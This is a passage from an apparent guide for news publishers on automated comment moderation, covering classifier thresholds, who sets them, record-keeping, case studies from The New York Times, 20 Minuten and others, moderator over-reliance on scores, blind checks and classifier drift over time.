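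These figures are an imperfect guide for newspapers, partly because all the items were German tweets, and the classifier is less accurate on tweets than on the comments it mainly learned from. The researchers collected the tweets over 15 weeks for an experiment on counterspeech. Of the 18,427 items in the "hateful" column, 3,937 were toxic but not hate speech, such as plain insults, so a newspaper that allows rudeness would find more of its rejections unjustified than the table suggests. The table also leaves out hateful tweets that scored below 0.5, so the 100% in the last row covers only the hateful items that people checked, and nobody knows how many others the classifier missed.

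The share of hateful or toxic tweets was also unusually high, at more than half. In *No Time Like the Present*, moderators rejected only 6.6% of newspaper comments (16,850 of 256,173) for any reason. If harmless items were ten times as common at every score, the precision of a 0.90 threshold would fall from 90% to 48%. A newspaper therefore shouldn't copy the Swiss thresholds, but it can set its own by using the same method of checking comments band by band.

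### Starting from the workload

Few moderators think in probabilities. Pavlopoulos, Malakasiotis and Androutsopoulos (*Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation*, 2017) trained a classifier on 1.6 million comments from Gazzetta, a Greek sports news site. They report that moderators were "baffled" when asked to set the two thresholds directly, but that they or their employers could easily say what share of comments they had time to check, such as 20% a day.

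The researchers therefore let them choose the workload and had a program find the thresholds. It took comments that moderators had already judged, sorted them by score and tried every possible lower threshold. For each one, it set the upper threshold so that the chosen share of comments fell in between. It then picked the pair that gave the best combination of two measures: the share of automatically rejected comments that deserved rejection (P_reject) and the share of automatically published comments that deserved publication (P_accept). The formula for combining them is

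F = 5 × P_reject × P_accept / (4 × P_reject + P_accept).

It gives more weight to P_accept, because the moderators worried more about publishing abuse than about rejecting harmless comments.

This is a sensible way to involve moderators, but the formula works better on some sites than on others. Gazzetta's moderators rejected about 30% of comments, so P_accept could vary a good deal. On a site where only 3% of comments are hateful, P_accept is 97% even if the software publishes everything, so missed comments, which worried the moderators most, would barely change the formula's result. A publisher with such a site should instead count missed comments per day.

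A publisher that fixes its workload is also weighing moderators' time against mistakes. If it has the budget to check only 5% of its comments, it has decided, in effect, that the mistakes further checks would prevent don't justify the expense. An editor should see how many mistakes to expect at that figure before accepting it. If doubling the workload from 500 to 1,000 comments a day would prevent 40 wrongful rejections, the editor can weigh those 40 comments against about an hour and a half of a moderator's time.

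### Why no threshold makes full automation safe

The most thorough test so far, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a better threshold would not make moderators unnecessary. Trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all from a single day in September 2022, with three people judging each tweet. On average, only 0.29% were hateful. The researchers then tested Perspective, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and the most popular open models for each language.

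No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. A site that used these models alone would have to delete a lot of harmless posts or leave a lot of hate online. Average precision combines a model's precision at every threshold into one score, which would be 1 for a perfect model. The best scoring model reached 0.31 in French, 0.12 in German, 0.11 in English and 0.02 in Turkish. Many of the mistakes were offensive posts that attacked no protected group. These made up 38% of the tweets with the highest scores, so even an extremely strict threshold would have flagged many of them.

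The same models were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. Suppose a site gets 10,000 comments a day, 300 of them hateful, and its classifier ranks comments equally well. Half of the hateful comments would then be among roughly the top 450, which one moderator could read in 75 minutes.

The researchers also simulated this arrangement for a whole platform, with moderators reading the tweets that scored highest for hate and early engagement. With the number of moderators Twitter reported in 2023, it would have prevented about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets. Preventing 80% in German would have cost around $21 million a year. The simulation assumes that moderators act quickly and recognise the hateful tweets they see, but it also assumes that three people read every tweet, which raises the cost. The main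 lesson for a newspaper is that a well-chosen threshold can't make up for having too few moderators.

News comments may be easier for software than tweets, because a higher share of them break the rules. Newer language models may also do better than GPT-5.1. However, GPT-5.1 only labelled each tweet "hate" or "not hate". A publisher that uses a language model in this way has no threshold to adjust, so it must rewrite the prompt to make the filter stricter or more lenient. It could instead ask the model for one of three answers, such as "clearly breaks the rule", "may break the rule" and "doesn't break the rule", and reject, review or publish the comment accordingly. It would still have to count how often each answer is right.

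Publishers should be suspicious of thresholds chosen on test sets that contain an unusual amount of hate. *NAIJAHATE* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro et al., 2024), a study of Nigerian Twitter, found an average precision of 83% to 90% on such test sets but only 34% on a random sample of tweets.

### Whose costs count

Gazzetta's moderators thought that publishing abuse was worse than rejecting a harmless comment. Ordinary users may think the opposite. Lammerts and colleagues surveyed 160 people about 40 tweets and the decisions a fictional platform had made about them. Half of the participants could use any number to express how strongly they agreed or disagreed, so someone who objected twice as strongly to one decision as to another could give a number twice as large. A threshold depends on how many times worse one kind of error is than the other, which the usual five-point scale can't measure.

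Participants objected more when the platform removed harmless posts than when it missed hateful ones. They were regular social media users paid to judge a few dozen tweets, so newspaper readers may feel differently, especially those who are often the target of hate. The moderators' view isn't neutral either, because they see abusive comments all day and their employer may be fined for publishing illegal ones.

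This disagreement matters most on a fully automated site. If a missed hateful comment is twice as bad as a wrongful rejection, the threshold is 0.33. If the wrongful rejection is twice as bad, it is 0.67. Comments scoring between the two would be rejected under the first view and published under the second. With moderators and r = 0.1, switching from the first view to the second moves the thresholds only from 0.05 and 0.90 to 0.10 and 0.95. Most disputed comments go to a moderator either way, so the outcome depends heavily on the moderator's own standards.

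*Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared these standards on ten real comments from the American news portal AOL, two each for violence, hate speech, sexual content, personal attacks and doxxing (revealing someone's private details). AOL's comment sections run on software from OpenWeb, which also trains the professional moderators. For each comment, Barnoy had the software's original decision and the moderator's final one. OpenWeb then asked 863 of its registered users whether each comment should stay on the site.

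Users made 8,588 decisions about ten comments and wanted to keep the comment in 66% of them. The software had published seven of the ten, and the moderators had approved five. The software and the moderators disagreed about four comments, including both examples of hate speech. The software published one of these examples but a moderator blocked it, and 58% of users sided with the software. The software held back the other but a moderator approved it, and users split almost evenly.

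Individual users agreed with the software 65% of the time and with the moderators 54%. Much of this gap is because the users and the software both let most comments through. Kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for this, was only 0.19 for the software and 0.09 for the moderators. Barnoy rightly warns against concluding that the software's decisions are better or more legitimate than the moderators'.

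When users chose to keep a comment, 38% of the time they said it wasn't toxic, and 35% of the time they said it was toxic but not enough to justify removal. They mentioned free speech or censorship only 8% of the time. Many users therefore agreed that a comment was unpleasant but wanted a higher threshold for removal. Age, gender, education and ethnicity explained very little of whether users sided with the software or the moderators, so a publisher couldn't predict their views from demographics.

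Ten comments are far too few to show how these groups judge hate speech in general. Users' decisions also varied within categories: 82% would have kept one of the two violent comments, and 51% would have kept the other. The participants were volunteers, and they saw no headline, conversation or username, which makes ambiguous comments harder to judge. OpenWeb ran the survey and covered modest research expenses, but it had no control over the analysis.

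The comparison with the software needs care because the software sent each comment it "published" to a moderator to check afterwards, so a moderator who blocked one was completing the process. The study also left out comments that the software rejected without human review. The result is still uncomfortable for a publisher that leaves moderation to a supplier, because one company provided both the software and the moderators, and they disagreed on four comments out of ten. AOL's readers could see the comments that the software let through until a moderator removed them.

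### Who should set the thresholds

The first threshold often comes from the filter's supplier. The supplier has seen many comment sections, and a small newsroom that hasn't labelled any of its own comments has little else to go on. But the supplier doesn't know how a particular newspaper weighs flagging acceptable comments against missing abusive ones, and it doesn't have to answer readers who complain. It may also favour thresholds that leave little for people to do, since a high rate of automation helps sell the filter. Its default is a reasonable place to start a test, and the newspaper should replace it once the results are in.

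The publisher's product team, which runs the website and its software, is better placed to do the calculations because it has the logs, can check whether the scores are calibrated and can estimate how many comments a change would affect. But it may favour whatever is easy to measure. A product manager can see every day how many comments appeared and how long the moderators' queue was, but will find it much harder to see that a reader left because of a slur or because the site rejected a harmless joke.

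The community editor, who leads the moderators, knows the house rules and deals with complaints about both kinds of mistakes. *Elicitation of Requirements for an AI-Enhanced Comment Moderation Support System*, based on eleven interviews at four German newspapers, found that staff needed more transparency and control over moderation software. That is a good argument for letting the person who has to work with the results set the threshold. The moderators at Gazzetta could express what they needed as a workload, so the experience there doesn't count against this argument. An editor can also judge a proposed threshold without knowing any formulas, by reading 50 comments that score just above it and 50 that score just below.

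However, community editors and their moderators see the comments that the software passes on to them, but seldom those it rejects automatically. They could easily believe that the upper threshold is working well even if it is rejecting acceptable comments. The product team should therefore send them a random sample of automatic rejections every week.

Lawyers should have a say on comments that could put the publisher in legal danger, such as threats or remarks that could prejudice a trial, and can require a low threshold for sending these to human review. They are less suited to setting the thresholds for rudeness or ordinary arguments. A published comment can lead to a lawsuit much more easily than a rejected one, so if lawyers set every threshold, the site would probably become too strict.

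An NGO can explain how much harm a comment does to the people it attacks, which editors who have never received such abuse may underestimate. But it may use the same scores for a different purpose than a newspaper does. Alliance F's volunteers looked for hateful comments to answer, so a false alarm took them only a few seconds to read. When a newspaper rejects comments automatically, every false alarm silences a reader. Volunteers could sensibly look at everything that scores above 0.50, while the newspaper sets its threshold for rejection at 0.90 or higher. The right threshold depends on what happens to the comments above it, but Kotarcic and colleagues gave every user of the classifier the same recommendation.

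The community editor should choose the thresholds, and the editor-in-chief should approve them because the newspaper is responsible for what it publishes. The product team can present two or three options, each with the number of wrongful rejections, missed comments and human checks to expect per day. The lawyer and the NGO can argue for giving more or less weight to each of these, and a reader survey can show whether the newsroom's weighting is unusual. The supplier should be able to change the thresholds only when the newspaper tells it to.

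### What to write down

A threshold of 0.97 means nothing to an editor who joins the newspaper two years later. Someone has to record why the newspaper chose it, what it was supposed to achieve and who agreed. Here is what such a record might look like for an imaginary German-language site with 10,000 comments a day:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule and scope | Hate speech, in all sections; dialect comments always go to a moderator |
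| Model | Version 3.2, in use since 1 November |
| Thresholds | Publish below 0.12, reject above 0.97, review the rest |
| Costs | A missed hateful comment is twice as bad as a wrongful rejection; ten checks are worth one wrongful rejection avoided |
| Evidence for the upper threshold | Of 200 comments scoring just above 0.97, 182 broke the rule (91%) |
| Evidence for the lower threshold | Of 400 comments scoring just below 0.12, 19 broke the rule (5%) |
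| Expected daily results | 90 automatic rejections, up to 8 of them wrong; 1,100 human checks; about 35 hateful comments published |
| Decision | Community editor, approved by the editor-in-chief on 20 November |
| Objections | The NGO wanted to reject above 0.90; the editor refused because 31% of the additional comments were acceptable |
| Temporary changes | The duty editor may lower the upper threshold to 0.93 for up to 48 hours |
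| Next review | 1 March, or before any change of model |

The thresholds of 0.12 and 0.97 differ from the 0.05 and 0.90 in the formulas because this site's scores aren't calibrated. The newspaper looked for the scores at which about 5% and 90% of comments broke the rule. It checked comments close to each threshold, since an average over all rejected comments would have hidden the doubtful ones. With 182 correct rejections out of 200, the true share could still plausibly be from 86% to 94%.

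The newspaper can compare each day's results with the expected ones. If the software rejects 250 comments on an ordinary day instead of 90, the community editor knows at once that something has changed. The objections are worth keeping because the newspaper can test them at the next review. If moderators find that the 31% figure was wrong, the newspaper should reconsider the NGO's proposal.

Newspapers also tighten their rules after a terrorist attack or during a riot, intending the change to last a few days, and then forget to loosen them. Pavlopoulos and colleagues report that Gazzetta occasionally told its moderators to be stricter, for instance during violent events. When five people later judged 1,500 of the site's comments by its normal standards, they rejected 326, while the moderators had rejected 432. The archive alone doesn't show which of the extra rejections were due to a temporary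 instruction. If the newspaper recorded the start and end date of every change, it could identify the comments affected and leave them out when it next trains or tests its filter.

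## Dividing the work between software and moderators

Thresholds determine which comments reach a moderator. The newsroom still has to decide in what order moderators read those comments and whether they may approve them in bulk. It can also use the software for other tasks, such as finding good comments to feature.

### Approving comments in bulk at The New York Times

Until 2017, moderators at The New York Times read almost every comment individually. There were 14 of them for about 12,000 comments a day, CNN (2017) reported, and the newspaper opened only 10% of its articles to comments. That June it introduced Moderator, a program it had developed with Jigsaw and the product company Instrument. The newspaper's community editor, Etim (2017), in *The Times Sharply Increases Articles Open for Comments, Using Google's Technology*, describes how it works:

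1. A model trained on the newspaper's past decisions estimates how likely a Times moderator is to reject each comment. It also predicts the reason, such as "inflammatory" or "insubstantial".
2. The moderator sees the comments as dots on a histogram, arranged by that probability.
3. The moderator reads the comments in a narrow band, such as those with a 15% to 20% chance of rejection.
4. If they are acceptable, the moderator can approve everything from 0% to 20% at once.

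This saves work because the moderator reads only the riskiest part of the group. If the comments just below 20% are fine, those with lower scores should be safer still. But if a moderator reads *n* comments and finds nothing wrong, the true share of bad comments in that band could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, which is 10% after 30 comments and 3% after 100.

The method also misses bad comments that don't resemble those rejected in the past. In The Verge's *Alphabet is helping The New York Times automatically flag offensive comments*, Etim gives the example of a newly coined insult for a politician: "There's no historical record of 'orange menace' needing to be rejected." A comment containing it might score 3%, far below the band that the moderator checks. Fortune (2017) reported that, during trials, Jigsaw's tool missed some modern slurs and wrongly rated "life's a bitch" as toxic.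 Moderators should therefore also read a few of the lowest-scoring comments before they approve a whole group.

The Times also let the software approve some comments automatically, about 20% of them at launch. Etim gave The Verge figures for one day in May 2017, when readers submitted more than 8,300 comments on opinion articles. If the software had approved every comment with a score of 10% or less, it would have published about 1,500, only 18% of the day's total. Moderators would have flagged 22 of those, or 1.5%. A higher cut-off would have allowed the software to approve more comments, but it would also have let more mistakes through.

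Etim describes software that approves comments automatically but not software that rejects them. A newspaper that automates only approvals will sometimes publish abuse, but software alone never rejects a reader's comment. According to Nieman Lab's *The New York Times, with a little help from automation* (2017), he also planned to vary the arrangement by section, so that some sections could stay entirely with human moderators while those with few rejections could be automated.

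Nine years later, people still do much of the work. On its current help page, *The Comments Section*, The New York Times says that its Community team moderates comments "with the assistance of technology". Comments appear faster during business hours than at night or on weekends, which suggests that software doesn't approve most of them alone. The newspaper still doesn't open every article to comments, citing "staffing constraints". The help page doesn't mention Moderator, so the software may have changed since 2017.

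### What to do with doubtful comments

The Swiss site 20 Minuten gives software more power by letting it reject comments as well as approve them. Utopia Analytics' *Utopia trained a tailor-made AI moderation model for 20 Minuten* describes the three-way rule in daily use. Before the site adopted the model, it needed 15 to 20 moderators, and comments often appeared after a long delay. When the site's product owner asked a moderator about the change, the moderator replied a few hours later that the queue was almost empty.

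An empty queue is a good sign only if the software is making good decisions, and Utopia's account of its own product includes no error rates. The queue would also be empty if the software were wrongly rejecting hundreds of comments a day.

The Financial Times uses the same supplier but began more cautiously. According to *Keeping the conversation clean*, an undated article in the series that Utopia paid for, the model learned from 200,000 reader comments. Moderators then checked every decision, and it took a couple of months to get the decisions right. After six months the community editor, Lucy Warwick-Ching, said the software caught most sexist and racist comments but was "not perfect". The newspaper made no moderators redundant. Its moderators used the time they saved to look for story leads and personal experiences in the comments and pass them on to journalists.

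The article also reports no significant complaints about unfair rejections. This is weak evidence, because many readers whose comments don't appear will leave without complaining or assume the comments are still awaiting review.

*Hybrid moderation in the newsroom* (Waterschoot, 2023) reports that at NU.nl, a Dutch online newspaper, software filters out toxic comments and moderators check the uncertain ones before they appear. Barnoy reports that some comments on AOL appear before a moderator has checked them.

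The best order for the moderators' queue depends on whether readers can already see the comments. If they can, as on AOL, moderators should start with the highest-scoring comments, because abuse stays on the site until they reach it. If the comments are still waiting for approval, as at NU.nl, the highest-scoring ones are the least urgent, because moderators will reject most of them anyway. Such a site would do better to start with low-scoring comments in busy threads, because the writers of acceptable comments miss the discussion while they wait. Both kinds of site need a maximum waiting time, since new arrivals could otherwise keep pushing the same comments to the back.

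### Warning the writer or closing the thread

Software can also score a comment before the writer submits it. If the score is above a threshold, the site asks the writer to reconsider. The writer can change the comment, abandon it or post it anyway, in which case it goes through the usual checks. A false alarm delays an innocent writer by a few seconds instead of getting the comment rejected, so a site can set a much lower threshold for warnings than for rejections.

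Warning people before they post also shows determined abusers which wording gets past the filter. A site can test whether warnings help by showing them to a random half of the writers whose drafts score above the threshold. Moderators then judge the comments both groups post, without knowing who saw a warning. Counting the people who edited their drafts isn't enough, because replacing a slur with a code word is also an edit.

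Closing a thread is a much blunter measure because it stops everyone from commenting. Before the Financial Times had the software, it closed some threads over the weekend because it had too few moderators on duty. The New York Times typically closes comments 24 hours after opening them, but according to Rajadesingan, moderators may close them sooner if they think further comments would add nothing substantial.

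Software should alert a moderator when the share of flagged comments in a thread is unusually high for that section of the site. The share is a better signal than the number of flags, which mostly picks out popular threads. If a filter wrongly flags 5% of acceptable comments, a friendly thread of 1,000 comments produces about 50 flags. The software should not close threads itself, because a small group could then shut down the discussion of any article it disliked by flooding the thread with abuse.

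### Recommending good comments

Moderators at NU.nl also choose comments to feature above the discussion. In 2020 they featured about three of the 278 comments on the average article. Finding them takes a lot of reading, so Waterschoot trained a model to suggest candidates, using 821,408 comments from that year.

The most useful information for predicting which comments moderators would feature came from outside the text. A model given only data such as the comment's length, its likes and how often moderators had featured the writer before had an F1 score of 44. A language model given only the text scored 13. Waterschoot's explanation is that moderators feature so few comments that many equally well-written ones go unchosen, which leaves the text model with little to learn from.

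An F1 of 44 would be terrible for a filter that deletes comments, but it can be good enough for a shortlist because a moderator can dismiss a bad suggestion in a few seconds. In a test on 30 articles, four NU.nl moderators saw the best-performing model's suggestions mixed with an equal number of random comments, without knowing which were which. They found something worth featuring among the suggestions for every article except one. They also did not choose 42% of the comments that NU.nl had featured, so two moderators can easily choose different comments and both be satisfied.

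A shortlist like this favours people who are already popular. The featured comments that the model found averaged 37 likes and 107 words, while those it missed averaged 3 likes and 49 words. Likes may also be a poor guide to what editors want. Research reviewed by Rajadesingan found that New York Times readers gave more recommendations to comments with swearing and partisan language, while moderators were less likely to choose these as "NYT Picks". Writers who received a Pick went on to comment more often and write better comments, though the Pick may not have been the cause. If being featured does encourage people, a site should reserve some suggestions for writers it has never featured.

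### How much work is left

If software decided 60% of the 12,000 comments that The New York Times received each day in 2017, the 14 moderators would have 4,800 left to review, or about 343 each instead of 857.

| Comments a day | Settled by software | Left for people | Per moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | None | 12,000 | 857 |
| 12,000 | 20% | 9,600 | 686 |
| 12,000 | 60% | 4,800 | 343 |
| 30,000 | 60% | 12,000 | 857 |

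The real workload was higher because the 14 included part-time staff, according to Digiday, and everyone has days off. If ten of them were on duty on a given day, the workload in the third row would be 480 comments each.

The 60% also overstates the time saved, because software settles the easy comments. If an easy comment takes five seconds and a hard one thirty, the 7,200 easy ones used to take moderators ten hours a day and the 4,800 hard ones still take forty, so the software saves only 20% of their time. A publisher can estimate its own savings by timing its moderators on the comments the software would leave to them.

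The last row shows what happens if the newspaper uses the software to open more articles to comments. The Times wanted to go from 10% of its articles to 25% immediately and to 80% by the end of 2017. If the newly opened articles had attracted as many comments as the old ones, the first step would have raised the total to 30,000 comments a day. If the software had settled 60% of those, the moderators would have had as many to read as before, and all of them would have been hard. The new articles probably attracted fewer comments than that, but a newspaper can't use the same saved hours both to run a larger comment section and to reduce its team.

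### What changed at The New York Times

Rajadesingan examined what happened after the Times introduced the software. The study covers 12 months chosen at random from the three years before September 2016, when the newspaper announced its work with Jigsaw, and the same calendar months four years later. The four-year gap puts each pair of months at the same point in the American election cycle. The data include 79,824 articles, 19,090 of them with comment sections, and 3.6 million comments.

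| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Articles on social issues with comments | 11.9% | 26.9% |
| Other articles with comments | 8.8% | 24.8% |
| Published comments scored as likely rejections | 27.3% | 26.9% |
| Published comments scored as toxic | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| Articles a prolific commenter wrote under each month | 9.3 | 11.5 |

The first two rows are estimates that adjust for differences such as an article's length and whether it was published on a weekend. They show that the Times opened many more articles to comments, though far from 80%.

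Rajadesingan concludes that the increase in open comment sections was smaller for articles on social issues, such as abortion and gun rights. The odds of an open comment section became 2.7 times as high for these articles and 3.4 times as high for the others, but in percentage points the two increases are almost the same, at 15 and 16. Crosswords & Games, Real Estate, Automobiles, Movies and Theater were among the sections that gained most, while U.S. and World news gained about as much as the average section. This is partly because the sections with the fewest open articles had the most room to grow, but it also fits Rajadesingan's explanation that political discussions still need a lot of human work, including fact-checking, even with software to help.

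To measure quality, the study used nine of Jigsaw's models to score 120,000 published comments, all from articles on social issues. Jigsaw had trained most of these models on the Times's own moderation decisions. No measure changed by more than 1.2 percentage points. Rajadesingan reasonably calls this minimal, though the share of comments scored as toxic rose by half, from 1.9% to 2.9%.

The Times had published every comment in the third row of the table, yet the model gave more than a quarter of them a score above 0.5 for likely rejection. If the newspaper had automatically rejected everything above 0.5, it would have lost those comments. The public version of the model may differ from the one the Times uses, but this result is a good argument for letting moderators sample from a histogram instead of having the software reject comments at a fixed score.

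Those who already commented a lot benefited most. Prolific commenters, about 7% of the total, commented on 11.5 articles a month, up from 9.3. Individual activity in the other groups hardly changed, but moderately active commenters grew from 34% to 41% of the total, while infrequent ones fell from 59% to 52%. These percentages don't show whether the infrequent commenters became more active or stopped coming.

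None of this proves that the software caused the changes. The Times gained many subscribers in those years, and the later months fell in Donald Trump's presidency, with its fights over immigration and the Supreme Court. Editors might have opened more articles to comments anyway. There was no control group, such as a similar newspaper that kept moderating by hand. The Times could have created one by using the software on a random half of its articles.

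The study also can't count wrongful rejections, because it includes only published comments. If readers submit 800 acceptable comments and 200 abusive ones, one system might reject only the abusive comments, while another also rejects 200 acceptable ones at random. Samples of the published comments would show the same quality under both systems, although the second wrongly rejected a quarter of the acceptable comments. Detecting the difference requires the rejected comments, which only the newspaper has.

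### What moderators want

Moderators generally welcome help with the obvious cases. Stockinger, Schäfer and Lecheler (2023), in *Navigating the gray areas of content moderation*, interviewed 18 professionals, who divided the comments that needed action into clearly problematic ones and "gray areas". They deleted the clear cases, sometimes automatically, and handled the rest by joining the discussion or encouraging better behaviour. They wanted more advanced tools but didn't believe these tools could deal with comments that depend heavily on context. The tram comment, "Send the whole lot back where they came from", is an example.

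According to Barnoy's summary of *Re-humanizing the platform* (Ruckenstein and Turunen, 2020), commercial moderators hoped that machines would take over the repetitive "cleaning" and leave them free for "care", such as building a good discussion culture. The moderators also worried that software couldn't keep up with new kinds of abuse.

Work beyond approving or rejecting comments can be a large part of a moderator's job. In research on The New York Times that Rajadesingan reviews, moderators study the article before the comments arrive, check readers' factual claims, highlight good contributions and pass criticism on to the newsroom. A manager who counts only comments per hour will miss this work and may conclude that software has made half the team unnecessary.

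In 2021, twelve moderators from German public authorities and public service media tried out a moderation dashboard on a debate about equality between men and women. The software flagged comments as toxic, often wrongly. All twelve liked the idea of such help but wanted to make the final decision themselves. Most checked the software's flags against other evidence, such as reader reports, the house guidelines or a colleague's view. One ignored its recommendations altogether after reading three that seemed wrong.

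When software handles the clear cases, it also changes the mix of comments left for moderators. The Financial Times article presents this as a relief, because the software absorbs most of the abuse. HIIG's *Inside content moderation* (2025), which is about large platforms, points out that the cases left for people are often the most complex and distressing. Both may be true at a newspaper, where moderators might read fewer slurs in total but spend more of their day on veiled threats and racism polite enough to get past the software. The newspaper should ask its moderators how the new mix affects them before advertising the software as good for their wellbeing.

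### When moderators trust the score too much

The moderator who gave up after three mistakes may have trusted the software too little. The opposite problem is over-reliance, when moderators accept a score without really judging the comment. This can start easily. In the German test, researchers showed participants a version of the dashboard that highlighted the words behind each flag. One moderator objected that you have to read a comment and understand its context, but then admitted to being grateful for the highlighting after two minutes and ready to block a long comment without further thought.

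Moderators' over-reliance on the software is hard to notice because it makes the software look accurate. If moderators agree with 95% of its suggestions, it may be right 95% of the time, or they may be clicking "accept" to get through the queue. When a newspaper trains its next model on those decisions, the new model will learn the old one's mistakes as if people had confirmed them. Even the Financial Times's check of every decision could have underestimated the errors if the moderators knew what the software had decided.

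Management can make moderators more likely to defer to the software. 20 Minuten gets a report from Utopia Analytics every two weeks on how consistent its moderators are, and uses it to train them. This can be useful, because moderators are not always consistent. But if such a report counted every disagreement with the software as the moderator's mistake, moderators would soon learn to agree with the software.

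A newspaper can measure moderators' over-reliance on the classifier's score by hiding it for a random selection of comments in the queue. Suppose moderators reject 70% of comments scoring between 0.8 and 0.9 when they see the score, but only 55% when they don't. The two groups of comments are alike on average, so the 15-point difference comes from showing the score. With 400 comments in each group, the true effect could plausibly be from 8 to 22 points. The simplest remedy is to show the score only after the moderator has made a first decision. This slows the work a little, but the moderator can still change the decision if the score helps them notice something they overlooked.

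The newspaper also needs blind double-checks of the comments that software decides alone, because hiding scores in the queue doesn't test those decisions. In these checks, a second moderator judges comments without seeing the score or the original decision. According to Poynter (2017), The Washington Post used a related check when training its filter, ModBot, in which engineers sent comments for another look if the moderators and the software disagreed. This finds mistakes efficiently, but unlike a random sample, it leaves out cases where a moderator agreed with the software because of its score.

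Each week, the newspaper could take 50 comments that the software rejected, 50 that moderators rejected and a larger number that appeared on the site, and shuffle them together for a second moderator to review. If the second moderator knew that the software had rejected all the comments in a batch, they might look for reasons to agree with it, or for mistakes. The second moderator should see the article and the thread, as the original moderator did.

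The comments that people rejected serve as a comparison for those that the software rejected. Suppose the second moderator would have published 9 of the software's 50 rejections, an apparent error rate of 18%. If they would also have published 8 of the 50 comments that their colleagues rejected, the software is hardly any worse than a colleague, and the newspaper should clarify its rules. If they would have published only one of their colleagues' 50, the newspaper should examine the software. Samples of 50 are small, so the newspaper should combine several weeks of results before it changes anything.

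The sample of published comments has to be larger than the sample of rejected ones because small error rates matter more among published comments. The imaginary site's software rejects 90 comments a day and publishes 8,810 without a human check. If 18% of the rejections are wrong, the software blocks about 16 acceptable comments a day. If 2% of the automatically published comments break the rules, the software publishes about 176 rule-breaking comments a day. A sample of 50 published comments would include only one of these on average, and could easily include none.

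## Keeping the filter accurate and replacing it

Blind checks show a newspaper how many mistakes its filter currently makes. The number usually grows even if nobody changes the software, because readers start using new words and discussing new subjects while the filter still relies on the comments it learned from. Researchers call this loss of accuracy "drift".

### Why filters decay

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", an English word for ham that became a political insult. A classifier trained on older text may treat the insult as a reference to food. Old words can also become more hurtful without changing their meaning, as some terms for Asian people did during the Covid pandemic.

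New users bring new language too. A newspaper that opens its sports pages to comments will get football slang that wasn't in its filter's training data. Some commenters also change their wording on purpose to evade the filter. They can repost a blocked comment with different spellings until one gets through, and others can copy the version that worked.

*No Time Like the Present* distinguishes two kinds of drift. In virtual drift, the comments change but the rules don't, as when readers start arguing about face masks. In real drift, the newspaper would decide differently on the same comment, for instance because of a new law or a stricter editor. If *x* is a comment and *y* the decision on it, virtual drift changes *p*(*x*) and real drift changes *p*(*y*|*x*). To repair the classifier after virtual drift, the newspaper needs labels for new comments; after real drift, it also has to correct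 old labels, because its archive contains decisions it would no longer make.

### What the pandemic did to one newspaper's filter

The German newspaper archive in *No Time Like the Present* runs from November 2018 to June 2020, so it includes the arrival of Covid. The researchers trained one model on comments from the first year and another on the same number of comments from the whole period, then tested both on unseen comments from the last eight months. The model trained only on older comments had an F1 score of 59.0, and the other scored 63.2.

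Most developers test a classifier on a random part of the archive and train it on the rest. This gives a higher score than testing on later comments, because the training data cover the same months as the test. In daily use, a filter has to classify comments newer than its training data, so a publisher should test on its most recent comments and train only on earlier ones.

| Month | Older comments only (F1) | Whole period (F1) | Gap |
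|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 65.5 | 69.3 | 3.8 |
| December 2019 | 62.1 | 67.2 | 5.1 |
| January 2020 | 64.1 | 65.1 | 1.0 |
| February 2020 | 59.3 | 63.6 | 4.3 |
| March 2020 | 52.5 | 64.2 | 11.7 |
| April 2020 | 53.2 | 61.7 | 8.5 |
| May 2020 | 53.7 | 62.4 | 8.7 |
| June 2020 | 47.3 | 57.2 | 9.9 |

The gap widened in March 2020, when readers began to write about little besides the coronavirus. The word "corona" appeared 123 times in the test comments from January and February and 3,019 times in those from March and April. The models used a list of the 3,000 most frequent words and word pairs and ignored any word not on it. A current language model would handle unfamiliar words better, but it might still fail to identify an unfamiliar insult.

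Old training data can't explain the whole decline, because the other model also lost 12 points between November and June. That model was also partly outdated, since only a third of its training comments came from the test months. The mix of comments probably changed as well. In June, the precision and recall of the model with older data were both about 60%, yet its F1 was only 47. That can happen when each figure is an average over accepted and rejected comments and one group is much smaller than the other.

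In a second experiment, the researchers split the archive into five four-month blocks, trained a model on 5,007 comments from each block, and tested each model on the other four. The models lost up to 31 points on later blocks but little or nothing on earlier ones. The researchers suggest that older news stays in the discussion, so people in 2020 still used words from 2019, but people in 2019 could not have used words that only came up in 2020.

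The researchers also review an Italian test in which two classifiers trained on tweets from 2015 to 2017 lost 23 and 28 points within six months when tested on data from 2018 and 2019. *HALTT* (2026), which presents a method for building a lexicon of hateful terms across more than a century, reports that studies consistently find sharp drops in performance on text written long before or after the training data.

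### The Swiss drift test

Kotarcic and colleagues trained their classifier up to six different dates and tested each version on later comments:

| Training comments | Test comments | F1, same period | F1, later comments | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2019 | July 2019–July 2021 | 74.5 | 51.5 | 23.0 |
| January–December 2019 | January 2020–July 2021 | 79.5 | 60.0 | 19.5 |
| January 2019–June 2020 | July 2020–July 2021 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 0.5 |
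| January 2019–December 2020 | January–July 2021 | 79.6 | 77.2 | 2.4 |
| January 2019–June 2021 | July 2021 | 79.1 | 78.9 | 0.2 |
| January 2019–July 2021 | January–March 2022 | 79.8 | 65.5 | 14.3 |

The researchers conclude that the classifier becomes less accurate the further the comments are from its training data, but the results in the table don't fit so simple a rule. The version trained up to June 2020 lost half a point, while the version trained up to July 2021 lost 14. If comments were spread evenly over the months, the average test comment for both versions was about six and a half months newer than the end of the training data.

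New events explain the early losses better than the passage of time does. The two versions that did worst were trained only on comments written before the pandemic, while the training data for the version that ran up to June 2020 included the pandemic's first months. The war in Ukraine, among other events in early 2022, may have contributed to the last drop, but Kotarcic and colleagues don't identify its cause.

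Other things changed besides the date. The earliest version had the least training data and was weaker from the start. The weighted F1 score also depends on the mix of hateful and harmless comments, which may have differed between the test periods. After deployment, the researchers tested the classifier on comments it had flagged, so the 2022 comments may not be comparable with those students had labelled earlier. The test is good evidence that a filter can become much less accurate within half a year, but it doesn't give a rate of decay that a publisher could use to schedule retraining.

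### Do language models drift too?

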